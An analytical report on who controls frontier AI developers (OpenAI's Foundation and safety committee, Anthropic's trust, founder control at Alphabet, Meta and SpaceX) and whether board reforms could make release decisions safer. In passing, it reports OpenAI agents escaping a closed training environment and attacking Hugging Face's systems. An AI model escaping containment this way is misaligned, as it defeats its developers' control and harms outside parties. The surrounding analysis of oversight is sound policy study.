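A foundation that holds most of a company's votes has more power than worker directors because it can replace the board. Such foundations are common in Denmark, where they control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. They have no owners, and their trustees must follow a charter that often requires them to preserve the company and give money to research or charity. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust also give people other than ordinary investors power over who sits on a company's board.

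Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish firms owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other Danish firms. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse than others. Foundation ownership therefore seems compatible with patience and commercial success.

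These are correlations, since founders were not randomly assigned to give their companies to foundations. A founder who does so may already run a cautious, profitable firm and want it to last, and founders are unlikely to donate struggling firms. Low debt and long survival could therefore come from the founder's choices or the firm's early success. These outcomes also mainly concern the safety of the company itself, and a firm can survive for a century while polluting a river.

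A foundation's purpose may not lead it to favor caution, either. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, its foundation wanted faster and more extensive changes to the board than the directors had proposed. The chairman and six other directors left. The foundation had enough votes to decide the board's membership, and it used them to speed up a commercial recovery.

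## Who governs the frontier AI developers

A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of Anthropic's. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders hold enough votes to choose the board. OpenAI has a committee of directors with explicit authority to halt the release of a model, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

| Developer | Who can elect and remove directors |
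|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; shareholders for the other three, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the vote |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Shareholders, with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes |
| Meta | Shareholders, with founder Mark Zuckerberg holding about 60 percent of the votes |
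| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Shareholders, with founder Elon Musk holding most of the votes |

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit business. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how the board dismissed its chief executive and then lost most of its members. On November 17, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the president and chairman, took no part in the meeting and resigned the same day.

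Investors and employees pressed the board to take Altman back. On November 20, Microsoft, a major investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat. Altman was not on the new board at first but rejoined it later.

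OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but they reinstated him because almost all the staff could have left together for Microsoft, which had promised to hire them.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous product. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who described a conflict between directors who favored commercial growth and those who favored the nonprofit's mission. Employees might react differently if a board delayed one model and could show them alarming test results.

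### The OpenAI Foundation and its overlapping board

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation but can appoint and remove all its directors, a condition OpenAI accepted in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. An ordinary public benefit corporation would balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, but the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

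The Foundation's control means less if the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control.

Suppose the company's board consists of the nine shared directors, and they vote five to four to release a model. If Kolter and Christiano opposed the release and nobody changed their mind, the Foundation's board would vote six to five against it and could then replace the company's directors. If the first vote were six to three, their two votes would not change the result.

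Under the memorandum, OpenAI had a year to add a second director who served only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026 met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He called these subjective estimates. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining its board.

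Two months earlier, OpenAI had appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Both work in a heavily regulated industry, but neither is an expert in AI safety.

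Altman appears to be the only OpenAI executive among the Foundation's 11 directors, so the board looks strong by the usual test of independence from management. But D'Angelo is the only other director who sat on the board that dismissed Altman. The remaining nine joined after Altman's return, so researchers would probably count them as co-opted, even though the Foundation's board formally appointed them.

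Some directors also have business interests that overlap with OpenAI's. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing documents from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. The campaign calls this pattern self-dealing. These interests give some directors a personal stake in OpenAI's growth, but they do not show that anyone acted improperly.

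### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that, under the memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. That is more authority than American banking rules give a bank's risk committee.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks, employees test a model and write reports on its dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends what to do. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

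*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the policy's provisions on the board. The committee receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from managers, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to "the Board". Managers may also decide without waiting for the advisory group.

The committee can halt a release by itself under the memorandum, but the framework suggests that it would have to persuade the full board. The memorandum should carry more weight because OpenAI made that commitment to a state official. Neither document requires the committee to approve every release, so managers can go ahead unless the committee learns of a problem in time and intervenes.

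Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the committee intervenes. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, points out that OpenAI does not have to disclose much about its governance. The committee could have privately persuaded managers to delay a model, or it could have accepted every proposal they made.

A power over releases also doesn't cover dangers that arise before release. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. Because OpenAI was still training the agents, the committee could have prevented such an incident only through its authority over safety procedures. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources, and *OpenAI Report Card* cites outside groups that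 doubt the Foundation has done so.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Directors can act on a danger only if someone tells them about it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with people outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their response, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups.

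During the Hugging Face investigation, Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wrote that he had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to humans, and had discussed that work with OpenAI's directors and executives. Jasmine Wang said she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

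OpenAI, however, called the three researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts come from interested parties, but whichever is more accurate, the dismissals could affect what the board learns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak openly. If so, the committee may hear less from employees who could tell it that a manager's report is too optimistic. The letter includes no survey or other measure of that fear. But Stelling and colleagues had already given OpenAI only 25 percent for protecting employees who speak up, compared with 90 percent for Anthropic.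 OpenAI scored low because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company divides power between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. The trust owns one special share with no economic value, which it uses to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly own another such share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

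Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but would not reduce their share of the vote.

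If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three classes to slow takeovers.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees:

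- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. He thought the founders' role might protect the company's mission, but that it also raised doubts about the trust's independence.

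Before the share sale, the trust had not filled all the seats that would give it a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors as of October 7. Common shareholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not filled a fourth seat, empty since May.

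The trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats. If they had voted together against the other three, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented such a tie at any time by filling the vacant seat.

Even with all seven board seats filled, the trust may not be able to choose four directors freely. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of the trust's seats carries additional approval requirements. In a serious dispute, control of the board could depend on that seat.

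The usual measure of co-option would be misleading for Anthropic. It would count every outside director as co-opted because they all joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, but the trust can remove the directors it elected and he cannot. The founders have more influence over the other three seats. Because Anthropic counts as a controlled company, Daniela Amodei can also serve on the committee that handles board nominations.

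Few outside shareholders could sue if the trust failed to follow its rules. Sharma reports that they would need at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares, held for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Anthropic's expected value at the time of the filing was $1.5 trillion. If the shares in that group made up half the company's value, the required stake would be worth $75 billion. A suit over the directors' duty to balance interests requires only $2 million in shares. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the trust's rules.

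### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Before each release, a team at Anthropic tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company can then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the plan for dealing with the risks are adequate, according to Sharma.

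The board and the trust must both approve the assessment only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risks from other companies' models. Suppose existing models create a 2 percent chance of a disaster and the new one would raise it to 2.2 percent. Anthropic could argue that this increase is small, but if ten companies in turn made the same argument and each added 0.2 points, the chance would double to 4 percent. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

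Outside that situation, trustees who want to stop a release have to work through the board. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They could advise the directors to order a delay. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That might take too long if managers planned to release the model within days.

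The trust does receive some information directly. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic promised in its policy to give the trustees its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before deploying the model. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The board now has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its members in October were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to let the board decide on a dangerous release. Delaware law would still let the directors impose such a rule themselves.

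The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but it is not publicly known to have removed one or stopped a release. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar, told ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Experts interviewed for the same report said Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society.

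### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Technology founders often keep control through shares that carry extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Company filings from 2025 show that Page and Brin held just over half of Alphabet's votes and that Zuckerberg held about 60 percent of Meta's. Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026.

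Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board, but Sundar Pichai is the chief executive. If Pichai wanted to release a model that they thought dangerous, they could vote together to replace the directors who supported him. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling founder is also the chief executive, so Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who try to overrule them. Either founder could also delay a model for safety reasons without risking removal by shareholders, so the decision depends heavily on his own judgment.

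The companies' published safety policies do little to limit that judgment. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's policy referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Meta promised to stop developing a model whose safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The promise might not cover a dangerous model if a competitor's model offered the same help.

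xAI said it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were serious enough. Its policy of August 2025 also replaced several firm commitments with optional ones. The February version, for example, had promised that outside experts would test its safeguards, while the August version said only that xAI might show them unredacted versions of its publications.

### What safety frameworks say about boards

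Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, based mainly on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the five developers' scores on board oversight and related measures. A score of 100 percent would mean the policy fully met the criterion.

| Company | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | Overall risk governance |
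|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 16% |

The median company scored 20 percent for risk governance overall. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and the Korean company Naver scored above 10 percent for having a risk committee on the board. At most companies, the chief executive had wide freedom to decide whether to proceed, with too little challenge from directors. A policy that combined the best provisions from all 12 companies would have scored 75 percent, so most of the missing safeguards already existed somewhere in the industry.

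These scores rate companies' written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic lost points for having no designated risk committee on its board, but it has since created one. However, version 3 of its policy removed its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not pause. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained this change publicly and at length.

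### Outside evaluators and internal auditors

Outside evaluators can give directors evidence that does not come from managers, but developers have often controlled what those evaluators could publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers then approved which private information METR could disclose.

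A few months later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, all 12 companies had scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Evaluators have since gained more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

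Korbak and colleagues had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. Instead, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

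In a November assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Directors could ask to see the full version, but outsiders cannot check whether the redactions were justified. The evaluators also cannot stop a release, so their warnings matter only if managers, directors or regulators act on them.

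Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that these auditors could examine a model's dangerous abilities, the security systems around it, or the rules for approving a release. Auditors reviewing a release, for example, could check whether managers had obtained every required approval and whether anyone had overridden an objection.

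Testing models directly gives the clearest evidence of their abilities, but the results soon go out of date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that pace, a company with one audit a year would release about three models between audits. Rules for approving releases change more slowly, so auditors could check them less often. Auditors would still need access to sensitive technical information to judge managers' safety claims, and wider access makes leaks more likely.

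### Legal duties and the White House accord

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. A framework must explain how the company manages risks from models used only internally, and which internal governance practices ensure that the company follows the framework. The law also requires an anonymous channel through which employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks can report serious dangers. At least once a quarter, companies must share these reports with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Directors therefore receive these warnings without depending on the chief executive, as a bank's risk committee does when the risk officer reports to it.

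The law does not require a safety committee or any particular kind of director, although Fan and Nguyen have proposed that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague promises are harder to break, so the fine may also encourage companies to write weaker frameworks.

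The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives boards a more specific role. Companies that sign it must assign someone, such as internal auditors, to check whether they are managing the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the underlying law, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies under that law up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

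All five developers and the chip maker Nvidia also made voluntary commitments in an accord with the White House, signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

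## Which findings carry over to decisions about AI safety and speed

American firms that had to appoint more independent directors went on to have steadier profits. That finding supports a similar rule for AI developers only if five premises are true:

1. The rule caused the change in the firms that researchers studied.
2. A similar rule would change an AI developer's board in the same way.
3. The risk that researchers measured rises and falls with the harm that people fear from AI.
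4. The developer's board has the information and authority to act in time.
5. Rival developers do not cancel the gain.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false, so it can be unlikely to hold even when each premise is probably true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent. The same reasoning applies to arguments about gender quotas, safety committees and other changes to a board.

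### A launch that pays for shareholders but not for society

Suppose a developer can launch a new model now or wait until it is safe. Launching now would earn $2 billion more, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model would cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value of $50 billion, so other people would bear the remaining $450 billion.

| | Gain from launching now | Expected loss | Result |
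|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $2 billion | 1% of $50 billion = $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion better off |
| Society, including shareholders | $2 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | $3 billion worse off |

A board that serves only shareholders will launch the model without waiting, but waiting is better for society unless customers would gain more than $3 billion from having the model sooner.

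Directors who cared only about the company would choose to wait only if they counted its own loss as more than four times its actual size. Appointing slightly more risk-averse directors is unlikely to make a board weigh the loss that heavily.

It takes a smaller change if directors also count other people's losses. Suppose they treat each dollar that outsiders lose as equal to w dollars of the shareholders' money. Outsiders' expected loss is 1 percent of $450 billion, or $4.5 billion, so the directors will wait if:

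0.5 + 4.5w > 2, which means w > 1/3

A director who cares about outsiders a little more than one-third as much as about shareholders will therefore vote to wait.

The decision also depends on how likely the directors think a disaster is. A board that serves only shareholders will wait if the chance is above 4 percent, because 4 percent of $50 billion is $2 billion. A board that counts everyone's losses equally will wait if the chance is above 0.4 percent. The two boards decide differently only when the chance is between those figures. If managers tell the directors that the chance is 0.3 percent when it is really 1 percent, even the board that counts everyone's losses will launch.

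Greater legal liability could change the shareholder board's decision. Directors would wait if the company stood to lose more than $200 billion, but a company worth $50 billion cannot lose that much. In theory, a law requiring the company to insure against the full $500 billion would make directors wait, since a fair premium would be $5 billion. But insurers might refuse to sell such a policy.

A public purpose lets directors count outsiders' losses, but it may not specify how much weight those losses should get. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that Anthropic's directors could always choose to put investors first. OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety questions, would ignore the $2 billion in the example and weigh only the model's benefits to humanity against the danger.

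Different appointers could choose directors who care more about outsiders, but they would need to fill enough seats to change the vote. Suppose a trust picks four of a board's seven directors. Those four count outsiders' losses at half their value, and the other three ignore those losses. The board will vote four to three to wait. If one of the trust's directors counts the losses at only a quarter of their value, that director will vote with the other three and the board will launch.

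### Why share prices are a poor guide to disasters

The studies with the best causal evidence rarely measure the kind of harm people fear from AI. A cutoff date in German law allowed a convincing test of worker directors, but the study measured investment and wages. A comparison between American firms that replaced directors and those that relabelled them suggests that the new directors reduced spending on research and acquisitions, but this spending doesn't measure danger to the public. The findings closest to a safety decision, such as faster recalls of medical products, come mostly from firms that chose their own directors, so they are weaker evidence of cause.

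The launch in the example would barely change the volatility of the company's shares. If their returns already had a volatility of 50 percent a year, adding a 1 percent chance of losing everything would raise the true figure to about 51 percent. In 99 years out of 100, the disaster would not happen and the share price would show no sign of the added danger.

The evidence on boards and research is just as hard to apply. Independent boards were associated with more patents in familiar fields. For an AI developer, a familiar project might be a larger version of its last model. Its staff would know how to test such a model and where earlier ones had failed. But a larger model may have dangerous new abilities, and unfamiliar research may produce better ways to control it. Favoring familiar research could therefore make a developer safer or more dangerous.

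### Why a board may be unable to use its power

A rule about who sits on a board may change nothing at a company that already complies. Almost all the OpenAI Foundation's directors come from outside the company, so requiring an independent majority would not replace anyone. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder could satisfy such a rule by choosing independent directors who share his views, and later replace any who opposed him. To limit a founder's control, a mandate would have to create seats that the founder does not fill, as German law does for workers, and enough of them to affect votes.

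Directors also need the support of people whom the company cannot easily replace. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI developers protected their boards from shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who stood to make a great deal of money. In February 2024, OpenAI employees were able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

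This theory fits the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, although the chapter calls its account speculative. According to Fan and Nguyen, the employees who signed the letter supporting him also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast. They might therefore have defended him even without a financial stake.

Employees may now be more willing to accept a delay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, but it does not commit signers to support a delay at one company alone.

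A board is more likely to act in time if managers need its approval. Under the safety policy of the Korean developer Naver, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. So managers have to bring their evidence to the directors before proceeding, although the directors may still depend on what managers choose to include.

### When rivals keep going

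Even a well-informed board that wants to protect the public could fail because of competition. Suppose the first company to launch a model like the one in the example will win all the customers, so no other company will launch one. If the developer waits, a rival may launch an equally dangerous model and earn the $2 billion instead.

Waiting costs the developer $2 billion whatever the rival does, but it prevents the $5 billion expected loss only if the rival waits too. If the rival has a 30 percent chance of launching, waiting prevents an average of $3.5 billion of harm, so a board that counts everyone's losses but only its own company's profits will wait. The same board will launch if the chance is above 60 percent. At 70 percent, for example, waiting prevents an average of only $1.5 billion of harm. An impartial board would also count the rival's profits as a benefit and would still prefer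 to wait, but few directors are likely to value a competitor's profits that way.

A very cautious board might even hurry to launch. Suppose the rival is certain to launch if the developer waits, and its model has a 2 percent chance of causing the disaster, for an expected harm of $10 billion. The developer's safer model has an expected harm of $5 billion, so launching it first would cut the expected harm in half if that kept the rival from launching. If the rival would launch anyway, the developer would add its $5 billion of expected harm to the rival's $10 billion.

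Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its own promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, a board member defended the change as a flexible alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

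Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a board designed to protect the company's mission accepted a looser safety rule. The decision alone doesn't show whether the directors correctly judged that a lone pause would do more harm than good or gave in to commercial pressure.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its commitments to delay depend partly on its competitors. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic cannot yet match their safety measures. In other situations, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not promise to.

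Such promises require information that competitors usually keep secret. If five developers would each stop once they knew the others had stopped, there may still be no developer willing to stop first. Outside evaluators could help by checking several companies and reporting whether each company's safety measures are adequate, without revealing how its models work.

Cooperation is easier in an industry with few developers. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with a 90 percent chance of waiting, independently of the others. The chance that all four wait is 66 percent, which is high enough for the public-spirited board in the example to wait too. With 20 such rivals, the chance would be only 12 percent. If there were four rivals but each had only a 70 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all of them would wait is 24 percent, which is too low for the board to wait.

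Developers have shown some willingness to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12, 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models that month "at a real competitive cost". This shows that a developer can pause for a while, but not that its board caused the pause.

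ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists global competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a lasting agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves would be harder still.

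In November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A board can commit its own company to such an agreement but cannot make other developers comply.

A legal mandate has an advantage over a voluntary reform because it would apply to every developer in the country. If American law gave each developer's safety committee the same powers, a cautious committee would have less reason to worry about falling behind American rivals, though it would still have to worry about developers abroad.

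### How well each kind of mandate carries over

There is no strong evidence that any of the main ways to change a board would improve AI safety. For each one, the table gives the most relevant finding, the weakest premise, and how well the finding carries over.

| Change to the board | Most relevant finding | Weakest premise | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Steadier profits and share prices | The rule would change an AI developer's board | Poor |
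| Gender quota | Steadier share prices in Norway but riskier banks elsewhere | The quota caused the change | Poor |
| More varied backgrounds | Steadier share prices and bolder research | Directors have good information | Partial |
| Safety experts | Banks with more financial experts took more risk before 2008 | The experts caused the change | Partial |
| Safety committee | No measurable fall in risk at banks | The committee can act in time | Partial |
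| Directors chosen by a trust or foundation | Less debt and longer survival at Danish firms | The outcomes measured track the harm feared | Poor |

**Independent directors.** Even if a mandate brought new people onto a developer's board, they might not understand the work. Outside directors worsened performance at firms that were hard to learn about. A director who cannot follow the safety evidence may refuse to approve a launch, which could protect the public, but they might refuse to fund an unfamiliar safety technique too.

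**Gender quotas.** The finding on medical recalls is the most relevant to a decision to withdraw a harmful AI model, but it did not come from a study of quotas. Recalls are also less useful for some AI models than for heart valves. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded.

Averaging the opinions of directors with varied backgrounds reduces mistakes in any industry, so this part of the argument carries over well to AI developers. But averaging doesn't help if all the directors rely on the same misleading report. They would be more useful at an AI developer if they could question the engineers and hear from outside evaluators.

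**Safety experts.** Expertise can make a board more or less cautious, depending on whom the directors serve. Suppose a board that serves only shareholders believes the launch has a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster. The company's expected loss would be $2.5 billion, so the board plans to wait. If an expert convinces the directors that the true chance is 1 percent, they will launch. A board that counts everyone's losses might at first believe the chance is 0.2 percent and plan to launch, but the same expert would persuade it to wait. Directors' purpose therefore matters as well as their knowledge, even if experts did not cause the extra risk at banks.

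**Safety committees.** The banks' risk committees worked alongside government examiners and could not veto a particular trade, so a safety committee that can halt a release might do more than the bank results imply. Even with that power, a committee that meets every three months could miss a launch that managers prepare in a few weeks.

**A trust or foundation** that chooses directors to serve someone other than shareholders directly addresses the problem in the example. Yet the evidence that this works is among the weakest, since the Danish findings are correlations and mainly concern the firms' own survival. Fried and Reiter add that successful firms such as Novo Nordisk have missions that fit closely with their investors' interests. These firms' foundations therefore seldom face the sharp conflict that an AI developer's directors might. Fried and Reiter found only three firms designed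 with such a conflict: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why boards might matter more at AI developers

The average effects in other industries may understate how much a board could change risk-taking at an AI developer. An ordinary company takes thousands of small risks that its directors never see, but an AI developer may take much of its risk in a few releases, which its directors could review.

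Suppose five developers each plan to release three major models a year. Fourteen of the 15 models have a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one has a 1 percent chance. If a board stops that release, it removes 88 percent of the year's total risk. A study of the developers' average caution might find no difference, because the board made only one decision that other boards would not have made.

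This is the strongest reason to keep considering board reform despite the weak results elsewhere. It holds only if directors can tell which model is dangerous and if most of the danger comes from releases. However, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while still in training.

Researchers will find it difficult to learn whether a reform has worked. Suppose a new rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster at each of five developers, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance that all five developers go a decade without a disaster would be about 60 percent with the rule and 36 percent without the rule. Ten safe years would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule helped.

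The technology may also change before researchers have results. Banks had nearly five years to create their risk committees, and researchers then needed several more years of data. In a similar period, AI developers may shift from releasing models publicly to running large numbers of AI agents inside their own companies. A committee that had been good at reviewing releases might then be overseeing the wrong decisions. Researchers could get quicker answers by studying near misses, for example by checking whether directors learned of a failed safety test and how soon they acted on it.

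### The case against self-appointed guardians

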